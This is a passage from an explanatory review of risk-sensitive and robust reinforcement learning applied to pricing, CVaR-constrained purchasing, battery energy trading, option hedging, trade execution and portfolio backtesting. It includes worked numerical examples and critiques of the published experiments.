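Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in a larger version of this problem. They generated price paths from a model with up and down moves, estimated the probability of a rise with a confidence interval, and trained one policy on the estimate and a robust policy on the worst case in that interval. They tested both on new paths from the true model and repeated the experiment 200 times. The robust policy earned more in the lower percentiles of payoff and less in the upper ones, and the difference grew with the width of the interval. They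 report percentiles but no average, so it is unclear how much the robust policy lowers the mean payoff.

Their main contribution was to scale robust methods to larger problems. Earlier methods needed a table of states, while theirs approximates the value of waiting with a weighted sum of features. They prove that the calculation converges if, for every model in the uncertainty set, γ times the probability of each transition is below its probability in the model that generated the training paths. They concede that this condition may look restrictive when γ is close to 1. In the two-month example, the condition fails because 0.99 × 0.55 is well above 0.45. It would hold only if the top of the confidence interval were below 0.4545, which would take about 46,000 months of data. The algorithm may still converge when the condition fails, but the proof does not cover that case. A version of the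 paper appeared at a conference the next year as *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (2014).

### Limiting the worst purchases

In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) modelled the agent as a buyer with a deadline. At each step she either accepts the current price or pays a small charge to wait, and the price then moves up or down by a fixed factor. They minimised the average cost subject to a limit on its CVaR, which here is the mean of the highest costs. As in the variance-constrained method, the algorithm learns how heavily to penalise risk along with the policy.

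They tried this with a policy gradient method and two actor-critic methods.

| Algorithm | Average cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| Policy gradient with CVaR limit | 1.11 | 1.76 |
| Actor-critic, risk-neutral | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, first version | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Actor-critic with CVaR limit, second version | 1.22 | 2.39 |

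With the policy gradient method, the buyer paid 27% more on average to reduce the worst costs by 16%. With actor-critic, the worst costs fell by 10% and the average rose by less than 2%. However, the ordinary policy gradient policy, which ignored risk, had a lower average cost and a lower CVaR than either risk-averse actor-critic policy. The actor-critic methods had probably settled on poor local optima, and the choice of learning algorithm mattered more here than the choice of objective.

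Chow and Ghavamzadeh list the shortage of examples in the tail as an open problem, and work on it continues. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) cites papers from 2024 and 2025 that, judging by their titles, present ways to optimise CVaR with fewer samples.

### Trading energy with a battery

A battery owner can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Petrik and colleagues used this problem to test their approximate method for minimising robust baseline regret. The state is the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price level. The action is how much to buy or sell, and the reward is the money from the trade minus the cost of the capacity the battery loses with each use.

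The owner knows how the battery responds to charging, and her trades do not affect the price, so she only has to estimate how the price moves among ten levels. Without that knowledge, she would have to estimate what follows each of 1,000 combinations of state and action.

This makes the error bound much smaller. A year of hourly prices contains 8,760 moves, or 876 per price level if they are spread evenly. With δ = 0.05, the L1 bound on each level's transition probabilities is then about 0.17. If the owner instead divided the same moves among 1,000 combinations, each would have about nine examples and a bound of about 1.96, close to the largest possible error of 2. In practice the moves are spread unevenly, because low prices occur more often than high ones.

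For the baseline, Petrik and colleagues merged the ten price levels into three and found the best policy for that simpler problem. This reasonably imitates a company that has a sensible rule and wants a more detailed one.

The evidence that the paper's method did best in most cases is thin, because the results are averages over only five runs. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five runs about 6% of the time. Five runs also provide very little evidence about safety. The paper does not report how many runs fell below the baseline, and even if none did, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

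The approximate method, which ignores the model's errors on the baseline's actions, is also odd for this problem because the battery's actions do not affect the price. The method treats tomorrow's price as known if the owner follows the baseline today and as uncertain if she does anything else. This in effect penalizes departures from the baseline, which may well be useful, but it does not describe the owner's uncertainty.

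The exact method does not have this fault, but its error bounds are not useful either. The discount factor γ was 0.9999, and the bound on the error in a policy's performance grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With an L1 error of 0.17, the bound is more than 1,000 times the largest return any policy could earn.

### Hedging with trading costs

A bank that sells a put option owes money if the share price falls. It can protect itself by selling borrowed shares, a position that gains value when the price drops. In theory the bank adjusts this position continuously, but every adjustment costs money.

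*Deep Hedging*, by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood (2019), treats this as a risk-sensitive decision problem. The bank chooses its trades to minimise

ϱ( − Z + Σ hₜ (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − C(h) )

where Z is what it owes on the option, hₜ the number of shares it holds at time t (negative if it has sold borrowed ones), Sₜ the share price and C(h) the total cost of trading. The function ϱ is a convex risk measure, a looser kind than a coherent one. The risk of a mixture of two positions is never above the same mixture of their separate risks, but doubling a position may more than double its risk. CVaR and the entropic measure both qualify, once their signs are reversed so that a high value is bad. A neural network chooses each trade, and the bank trains it on simulated price paths.

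Suppose a share at $100 will go to $110 or $90 with equal probability, and the bank owes $10 if it falls. If trading were free, the bank could sell half a share and lose exactly $5 in both cases. But suppose each share sold and bought back costs $2. Selling half a share then loses $6 in both cases, while doing nothing loses $5 on average but $10 half the time. A bank that minimises its average loss does not hedge, and one that minimises the mean of the worst tenth of its losses sells the half share. How much protection is worth its cost therefore depends on the objective, and the classical theory cannot determine it because it assumes free and continuous trading.

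The published experiments used prices simulated from the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random. They can show that the network finds a good hedge for that model, but not how the hedge would perform if the model were wrong. An optimiser will exploit any mistake in the model that looks profitable. For example, if the simulated share price drifts upwards slightly too fast, the network may hold extra shares to profit from the rise, leaving the bank with a speculative position that it mistakes for a hedge.

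Buehler and Wood worked at J.P. Morgan, so the idea had a large bank's attention from the start. This is some evidence that practitioners found the problem well posed, but not that the method reduced losses. Establishing that would require comparing the bank's own trading results with those of its previous hedging rule.

### Selling a large holding

Replaying logged prices is unreliable when the trader's own orders move the price, which is the main difficulty in executing a large order. Almgren and Chriss set out the classic model in 2001. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the trader to price changes in the meantime. They choose the schedule that minimises the average cost plus λ times its variance, where λ is the trader's aversion to risk.

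Suppose a fund must sell 100,000 shares, and its sales each day lower that day's price by $1 per 100,000 shares. The price also moves randomly, with a standard deviation of $1 a day.

| Schedule | Average cost of moving the price | Standard deviation of proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | $100,000 | $0 |
| Equal parts over two days | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Equal parts over ten days | $10,000 | about $169,000 |

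A replay of recorded prices would leave out the middle column. The first schedule would then appear to have no cost or risk, and a learning algorithm trained on the replay would not be rewarded for spreading the sales. The fund needs a model of its own effect on the price, which it can estimate only from orders that it or others placed. The retailer has the same problem, because its logs contain little data on actions the old policy rarely took.

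### Choosing a portfolio from many backtests

Portfolio rules look better suited to replay, at least for a small investor. The investor can test a rule on 20 years of prices in seconds, but testing many rules this way brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

Suppose an investor tests 1,000 trading rules on five years of returns, and each rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over five years is about 0.45, so if the rules are independent, the best one will have an estimated ratio of about 1.45, high enough for many funds to advertise. A held-out period removes this bias if the investor uses it only once. But she probably already knows which kinds of rule did well in that period, so it is hard to treat the data as unseen.

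Researchers make such choices too. Tamar and colleagues first used the same type of polynomial features as Li and colleagues to describe prices, then switched to other features because those performed significantly better. This is ordinary practice, and they report it openly. It does little harm with simulated prices, since researchers can always generate new price paths. When there is only one recorded history, each such choice makes that history a weaker test of the resulting policy. Li and colleagues suggest choosing between candidate policies by replaying them on separate data, but leave this to future work.

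Trading costs can also reverse a result. If a rule replaces the whole portfolio every month, the investor sells and buys its full value 12 times a year. If each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the investor pays about 2.4% of the portfolio's value a year, which is more than most rules could be expected to gain.

### Is any of this a guarantee about a live market?

None of the results above is one. Each theorem concerns a model of the market, and only one of the experiments used recorded prices.

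| Work | Prices in the main test | Costs included | What the theory promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | recorded, 2002–2006 | none | a limited shortfall, if price paths are independent |
| Tamar and colleagues | simulated | none | convergence, under a strict condition |
| Chow and Ghavamzadeh | simulated | a charge for waiting | convergence to a local optimum |
| Petrik and colleagues | simulated | separate buying and selling prices, battery wear | no loss against the baseline, for the exact method only |
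| *Deep Hedging* | simulated | trading costs | a large enough network can come close to the best hedge in the model |

Only the guarantee from Petrik and colleagues involves a baseline. To apply it to real electricity prices, the owner would have to assume that the price will keep moving among its ten levels with the same probabilities as in her data. A new power station or a cold winter could change those probabilities within months.

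In advertising, companies settled such doubts with live tests, and Meta could test its bidding parameters in a week. An investor would need much longer. Suppose a new portfolio rule earns on average two percentage points a year more than the old one, both have an annual volatility of 15%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. Comparing them over the same period removes most of the market's movements, as the joint comparison in a simulator does. Even so, the investor would need about 35 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. Putting more money into the new rule would not shorten the wait, because every dollar is exposed to the same market movements.

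Batteries are more promising, because they can complete a cycle of buying and selling every day. If a new policy earns $5 a day more than the old one, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of $50, the owner could detect the gain with the same reliability in about 620 days, assuming the days are roughly independent. To make the comparison, she could simulate the old policy over the same days, using the battery's known physics and the actual prices.
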